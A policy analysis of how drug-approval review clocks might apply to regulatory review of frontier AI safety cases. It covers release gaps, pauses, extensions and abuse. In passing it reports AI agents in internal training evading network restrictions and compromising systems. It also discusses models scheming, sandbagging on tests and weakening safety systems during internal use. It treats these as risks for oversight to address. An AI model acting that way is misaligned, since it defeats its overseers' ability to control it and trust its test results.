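Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law gives officials a period in which to review a model before release. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

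Mintz (2026), a law firm's monthly review of AI policy, describes both as disclosure-only and notes that Illinois has become the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

The table puts the drug lawyer's questions to each set of rules.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Can it stop, and who can stop it? | Default at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | The developer gives the government access | The order has no rule on pauses; the framework is secret | The developer may release the model |
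| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Department issues a directive | There was no published time limit to pause | The model stays restricted until the department acts |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer puts the model on the EU market | The developer can send the full report 15 business days late if the AI Office accepts its good faith | The model stays on the market |
| California, transparency report | The developer deploys the model | No | The model stays on the market, and the state can seek a penalty |
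| New York, from January 2027 | The developer learns of a safety incident | No | The model stays on the market, and the state can seek a penalty |

In four of the five rows, the model stays available after a missed deadline. Unlike a drug company waiting for approval, an AI developer loses nothing if the AI Office is slow, and the public bears the risk if the office reads the report too late.

### How often developers release new models

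The length of a review period is hard to judge without knowing how soon the next model will arrive. The table shows the gaps between successive flagship releases from Anthropic and OpenAI from May 2025 to February 2026, before the US government began to intervene.

| Developer | Earlier release | Next release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | 75 |
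| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 29 |

The median gap is 75 days and the average is 77. Both depend on what counts as a major release. Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, on 29 September 2025. Including it would split the 111-day gap into 55 and 56 days. But some of these releases were modest updates, and a regulator might not have wanted to review each from the beginning.

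OpenAI kept up a similar pace in 2026. It made GPT-5.6 generally available 210 days after releasing GPT-5.2, and released GPT-5.5 in between. The EMA's limit for reviewing one medicine is also 210 days.

### How long outside testers have had

Developers seldom publish how many days outsiders spend with a model before release. Anthropic reports thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5's safeguards in the "weeks" before launch. That total includes work by Anthropic's own teams as well as the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations. It can't be converted into a review period, because two thousand hours could be 50 people working for one week or five people working for ten weeks.

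OpenAI is similarly vague about GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship in that series, which it spent "multiple weeks" testing for weaknesses. Its automated search for ways around the safeguards used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip. A thousand such chips would finish that in about 29 days, and ten thousand in about three. Paying for more computers can therefore speed up some safety tests, but not a 36-week kidney trial. Outside experts also tested the safeguards by hand and were to continue during the limited release.

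METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to an early version of OpenAI's o3 three weeks before the model's release in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that month that some other testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

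## What would these rules mean for reviewing AI safety cases?

Most of the drug regulators' clock rules would carry over to AI safety cases, but pausing the clock would be riskier, because the developer could retrain the model during the pause and thousands of its staff could already be using it. A drug doesn't change while its review is paused, and hardly anyone takes it outside clinical trials.

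### Is the FDA a good model for AI?

Daniel Carpenter, who studied how deadlines affect the FDA's decisions, has also examined whether a similar agency could approve AI models. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Each power strengthens the other, because companies that can't sell a drug without approval test it the way the regulator wants.

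This works for drugs partly because the regulator can see which molecule it is judging, which company is responsible, and that the trials are taking place. It also knows most of what could go wrong, such as liver damage, which researchers have studied for decades. Frontier AI meets these conditions less well. Other companies can train a model further or build software around it that changes what it can do. Testers tend to look for failures that people have already imagined. Banks' stress tests before 2008 had the same weakness and didn't allow for a large enough fall in house prices.

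Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to requiring approval for AI are enforcing the rules and the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk, but they don't conclude that it is impossible. The US drug law of 1906 didn't give the government power to reject new medicines, and review before sale began only in the 1930s.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, is more favourable. It recommends an approval gate just before a model becomes widely available, with the burden of proof on the developer. It argues that a gate works best once a risk is identifiable but before it can spread. Until good standards exist, the regulator could ask for disclosure and exploratory evidence instead of fixed test results. It also warns that high compliance costs could favour large companies, and that the FDA's methods suit products with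 narrow uses.

Others disagree about whether to require approval at all. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports approval for frontier models but says governments must take several preparatory steps first. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech looks like unconstitutional censorship in advance, and it doubts that "proven safe" has a clear meaning. The FDA itself is still working out how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before they go on sale, and it asked for views on this in August 2026 (FDA, 2026).

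This debate is mostly about whether AI needs an approval gate and where to put it. How the review clock should run is a further question, and the drug rules can suggest answers only by analogy.

### What makes a safety case unreviewable

A completeness check would test whether the reviewers have enough to work with. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows what can be missing. It examines a public safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind said that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of them.

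The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit but found gaps that more testing wouldn't fill. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers wrote their own definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. They couldn't tell how long the conclusion would stay valid, which teams at Google would use the model, or whether "the model" included tools, memory and safeguards. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or written it as research. If it was research, DeepMind might have sent a regulator something more complete.

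These are filing issues under the FDA's distinction, because a reviewer can spot them without judging the science, and ten days should be enough to do that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that a safety case can serve different purposes, so the first item on the checklist could be which decision the case supports. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been working closely with the developer, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

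Some of the reviewers' other criticisms are review issues. DeepMind assumed that severe harm requires stealth. The reviewers countered with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. Judging how much that example weakens the argument takes more than a quick check.

They also objected that DeepMind hadn't ruled out that Gemini was deliberately underperforming on the tests. Developers may not know how to rule this out, so a regulator that required it at the filing stage might refuse every application. Regulators will find it hard at first to separate the two kinds of issue, because there is little settled practice to put into a checklist. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases for AI alignment, and none of the work it cites has gone through formal peer review.

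### Pausing for answers and extending for new evidence

A clock stop would give the developer time to answer reviewers' questions. Some answers should come much faster than in a drug review, since a developer can rerun an automated test in days. Others would be slow, for example if the developer had to retrain the model or bring in outside experts to attack its safeguards. A 30-day cap on the stop would leave enough time for the quick answers, but most of the slow ones would have to wait for a new review.

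The number of pauses matters as much as their length. Licensing a NuScale nuclear reactor in the US cost $500 million and involved 4,000 requests for information. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) attributes this to the formal exchanges between organisations rather than slow work inside the regulator. If an AI regulator asked 1 percent as many questions and stopped the clock for a day each time, the pauses would add 40 days. The EMA avoids this by collecting its questions into one or two lists, and an AI regulator could do the same.

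An extension would suit major new evidence, because the reviewers are the ones who need more time. The FDA extends a review only when approval in the same cycle looks possible. That rule would be too narrow for AI, where the important evidence might be unfavorable and come from outside the application. For example, on day 50 an independent researcher might report a way around the model's safeguards. The reviewers should be able to extend the review to check the report, rather than having to ignore it or refuse the model because of it.

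### When the model changes

Retraining, new data, new tools and changes to the surrounding software can each alter a system's risks and invalidate earlier evidence, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). A regulator would therefore need a rule for when a change restarts the review.

Suppose reviewers find on day 40 of a 60-day review that a model gives useful help with a dangerous task, and the developer retrains it to stop this. If any change to the model restarts the clock, the developer has a reason to dispute the finding or add a crude filter instead of fixing the model. If changes never restart the clock, the reviewers could approve a retrained model they have never tested.

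Under the FDA's rules for medical software, as the Ada Lovelace Institute describes them, a company can submit a change control plan before approval. It can then make the planned changes without asking the FDA again, though a new use still needs a new approval. An AI developer's plan might cover bug fixes and stricter filters but not training that makes the model more capable.

Changes between full reviews could get a short review, much as small corrections to a drug application do, if the developer shows that the new version is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Comparing every version with the last one that passed a full review would keep small increases in risk from accumulating. If each version could instead be 2 percent riskier than the one before, the tenth update could be 22 percent riskier than the original.

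### How a 60-day review takes 120 days

The table follows a hypothetical safety case through a 60-day review with a ten-day completeness check, one pause and one extension.

| Calendar day | Clock day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | The developer submits the safety case |
| 10 | 0 | The regulator accepts it and the clock starts |
| 50 | 40 | The regulator sends its questions and the clock stops |
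| 80 | 40 | The developer answers and the clock restarts |
| 95 | 55 | The developer sends major new evidence and the regulator adds 20 days |
| 120 | 80 | The regulator decides, on time |

The agency used 80 days, the developer used 30 and the completeness check took ten.

Four months is long compared with the time between AI model releases. According to release dates published by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 came out four to 14 weeks apart, and Anthropic's Opus models from Opus 4 to Opus 5 came out six to 16 weeks apart. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-5 for a 120-day review on 7 August 2025, the day it released the model, the review would have ended on 5 December. By then GPT-5.1 had been out for about three weeks, and GPT-5.2 came out six days later.

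The next table compares several versions of the review with these 12 gaps between releases.

| Version of the review | Total days | Gaps shorter than the review |
|---|---|---|
| No pause or extension | 70 | 6 of 12 |
| 20-day extension only | 90 | 10 of 12 |
| 30-day pause only | 100 | 11 of 12 |
| 30-day pause and 20-day extension | 120 | 12 of 12 |
| 60-day pause and 20-day extension | 150 | 12 of 12 |

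Even without pauses, the next model would have been ready before the review ended about half the time. If pauses were as long relative to the time limit as the EMA's were in 2025, they would average 45 days, and a review with one extension would take 135 days.

These gaps probably overstate the problem, because developers facing a review would save up small updates and submit fewer models. The competitive damage also depends on who else has to wait. If every developer waits 120 days, their models appear in much the same order. But the median model has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capability index for only about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A model that was the best in the world when its developer submitted it will therefore often have lost that position before it goes on sale if some developers are outside the regulator's reach.

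The regulator would also need enough staff. Barrett and colleagues had six reviewers who each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. That covered one round of review for one kind of risk. If a full safety case had three such parts and each needed two rounds, the work would take 24 person-months, about half the staff time the FDA puts into a new drug. OpenAI released a model every 56 days on average in this period, so that company alone would keep about 13 reviewers busy full-time. The regulator would need more staff if it ran its own tests.

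### If the time runs out

The effect of a pause depends heavily on what happens by default when the deadline expires. The table shows the earliest day the developer could release the model in the 120-day example under two defaults. The last row assumes no pause or extension.

| What happens | The model waits for a decision | The developer may release the model at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator decides on time | Day 120 | Day 120 |
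| The regulator is 40 days late | Day 160 | Day 120, without a decision |
| The developer never answers, and the clock stays stopped | Never | Never |
| The developer never answers, and the clock keeps running | When the regulator approves it without the answers, if ever | Day 70, with the questions still open |

If a developer can't release its model until the regulator decides, answering questions slowly mostly hurts the developer. The regulator has more reason to misuse clock stops, since the paused days don't count toward its deadline. If the developer may release the model at the deadline, stopping the clock prevents it from ignoring questions until time runs out. But the regulator could then also use questions to block a model it has no grounds to refuse.

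A limited release could be a compromise. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests giving a new model to a small group first, such as vetted researchers, much as a clinical trial exposes only some patients to a drug. If the regulator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model to such a group but not to the public. That would make the delay less harmful and might produce useful evidence. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which opposes requiring approval, also says it is reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful models.

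### Why waiting is less safe than it is for a drug

Unlike a drug trial result, a test of an AI model's safeguards may no longer be valid four months later, even if the model hasn't changed, because attackers have had more time to find ways around them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case as an ongoing process for this reason, with assumptions that developers have to revisit as threats and capabilities change.

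The wider evidence also goes out of date quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that four leading developers released major models within 25 days in late 2025. The International AI Safety Report, an annual review of the science, needed two updates that year to stay current.

If test results might go out of date during a review, it would make more sense to repeat only the tests that depend on what attackers can do, shortly before the review ends, than to give results an expiry date. An expiry date could make approval impossible. If results expired after 90 days and the review took 120 days, every safety case would go out of date before the decision.

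Internal use is a bigger problem, because a model could do harm inside the company while the clock was stopped. The DeepMind safety case covered internal use, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They describe how a model in internal use could weaken the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff relied on it too much, and leave gaps that a later model might exploit.

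Serious incidents have already happened before release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. An approval gate just before release would have come too late to prevent this.

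*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring developers to submit a risk assessment earlier, before a large training run. The assessment could possibly take the form of a safety case, and developers might eventually need approval to begin the run. This would cover internal use, but reviewers would be judging a model that didn't exist yet.

Internal use would also give the developer less reason than a drug company to answer quickly, because the developer could use the model to write code and help build its successor while the clock is stopped.

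Pausing a review protects the public only if the law forbids release in the meantime. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies comply because they can't enter the market without approval, while large technology firms often treat fines as a routine yearly expense. Under current US federal and EU law, a developer could still release its model while the regulator's clock was stopped.

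Even a legal bar would reach only some developers. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies could move their work to countries with weaker rules. Large training runs may be detectable because they need a lot of computing power, but smaller companies that modify an existing model would be harder to find. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style rules fit specific applications of AI better than the underlying models, because a regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for a particular use. Reviewing specific applications would at least give reviewers a narrower question to answer in 60 days.

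### How each side could abuse a pause

Suppose the regulator has fallen behind. On day 59 of 60, it asks the developer to clarify a footnote. The clock stops while the reviewers keep working, which can give them up to 30 more days without missing their deadline. The developer can shorten the pause by answering the same day, but if the rules allow more than one pause, the reviewers can stop the clock again by asking about another footnote.

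A developer could abuse the pause by filing too early. Its safety case would have every section the completeness check requires, but the tests behind it would be only half finished. In the 120-day example, the developer would have 80 days between filing and answering to finish them. The reviewers would have spent 40 of their 60 days on evidence that was about to change, leaving only 20 for the final results unless they extended the review. The EMA complains about similarly premature drug applications.

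Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies have a strong incentive to behave well, because much of their future profit depends on products the regulator has yet to judge. The same should be true of AI developers, perhaps more so, since they would submit another model within months. Reviewers would soon learn which companies filed too early. But this dependence would also shield the regulator from criticism, because a company that will soon need a favourable decision may not want to complain about a pointless question.

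### Limiting the abuses

The simplest way to handle the day-59 question is a cut-off. Reviewers could still ask questions after day 40, but the clock would keep running while they waited for the answers, so they would have a reason to ask important questions early. If a question arose late for good reasons, they would have to resolve it in the remaining days or use it to justify the one extension.

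A limit of one extension, as in the FDA's drug rules, would also help. But a second serious discovery could then force the regulator to refuse a model that it might have cleared with two more weeks of work.

A cap on the pause would limit both kinds of abuse, but only if exceeding it had consequences. The EMA has caps, yet some pauses have lasted much longer. The regulator could treat an unanswered application as withdrawn, as the new EU medicines law will in some cases, but this would deter AI developers less than drug companies. A drug company that has to start again may lose a year, while an AI developer could abandon the review and submit its next model a few weeks later. A 30-day wait before refiling would discourage this, but it would also penalise a developer that withdrew because it had found a real danger.

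Limits on internal use would address the largest gap in the comparison with drugs. The regulator couldn't ban all use during a pause, because the developer needs to run the model to answer the regulator's questions. But it could limit the developer to testing and repairing the model, and forbid it to use the model to build a successor or let the model act unsupervised outside a closed test environment.

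Such limits would be hard to check from outside. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent team inside each leading developer, with the access of an employee and the power to stop certain actions, including large training runs and releases. All the developers would pay into a common fund, so that none would be paying its own supervisors. Without someone in that position, a regulator would mostly have to rely on the developer's own account of how it was using the model.

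The same authors want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a developer moves on to the next model before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. Pausing the regulator's clock could hide this debt, because the clock would show nothing unusual if the developer started training a new model while questions about the old one were still open.

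Publishing the clocks is the easiest of these remedies, because a developer can do it without waiting for a law or for its competitors, but it is also the weakest, because it can only reveal abuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate the figures, for example by starting the building clock late, so they want the supervisor to keep both clocks. They also warn that the length of a check does not show how good it was.

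### The case against any fixed deadline

Nobody knows how long it takes to find out what a new model can do. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, but the company understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. That took about two months, even with full internal access. A 60-day review starting when the engineers first saw the traffic might have ended just before anyone understood it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that reviewers should complete a list of checks fixed in advance, without a deadline set by the developer. The studies linking FDA deadlines to later safety problems are another reason for caution about deadlines.

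A regulator without a deadline can block a model indefinitely without refusing it or giving a reason, and an understaffed one might do so by accident. Slow reviews can also lead politicians to impose a deadline. In May 2025, an executive order required the US nuclear regulator to finish its reviews of new reactors within 18 months.

A deadline for regulators to decide is easier to defend than a deadline after which the developer can release the model without a decision. If the model has to wait for a decision, reviewers who still have serious doubts on day 60 can refuse it and explain why, and the developer still gets an answer on time.

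### The case against any pause

If the regulator can refuse a model on the last day, it may not need to stop the clock. Suppose one important question is still open, and the developer needs 30 days to answer it. If the regulator pauses the clock, it decides on day 100. If it doesn't, it refuses the model on day 70, the developer answers on day 100, and a 20-day second review ends on day 120.

The pause saves only 20 days. For drugs, a refusal can add a year or more, and patients may die waiting. AI developers can often fix problems faster, so refusing a model could do much less harm, provided the regulator guarantees a quick second review. The public record would also be clearer, because it would show a refusal and the reason for it instead of a deadline met after an unexplained gap. Developers would have a stronger reason to finish their tests before filing.

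This argument is weakest where it assumes that reviewers will be willing to refuse a model. Refusing a leading company's new flagship over one open question would make headlines and could move the company's share price, so some reviewers would approve the model with the question unanswered. A single pause of up to 30 days, unavailable for questions raised after day 40, would let them wait for the answer.
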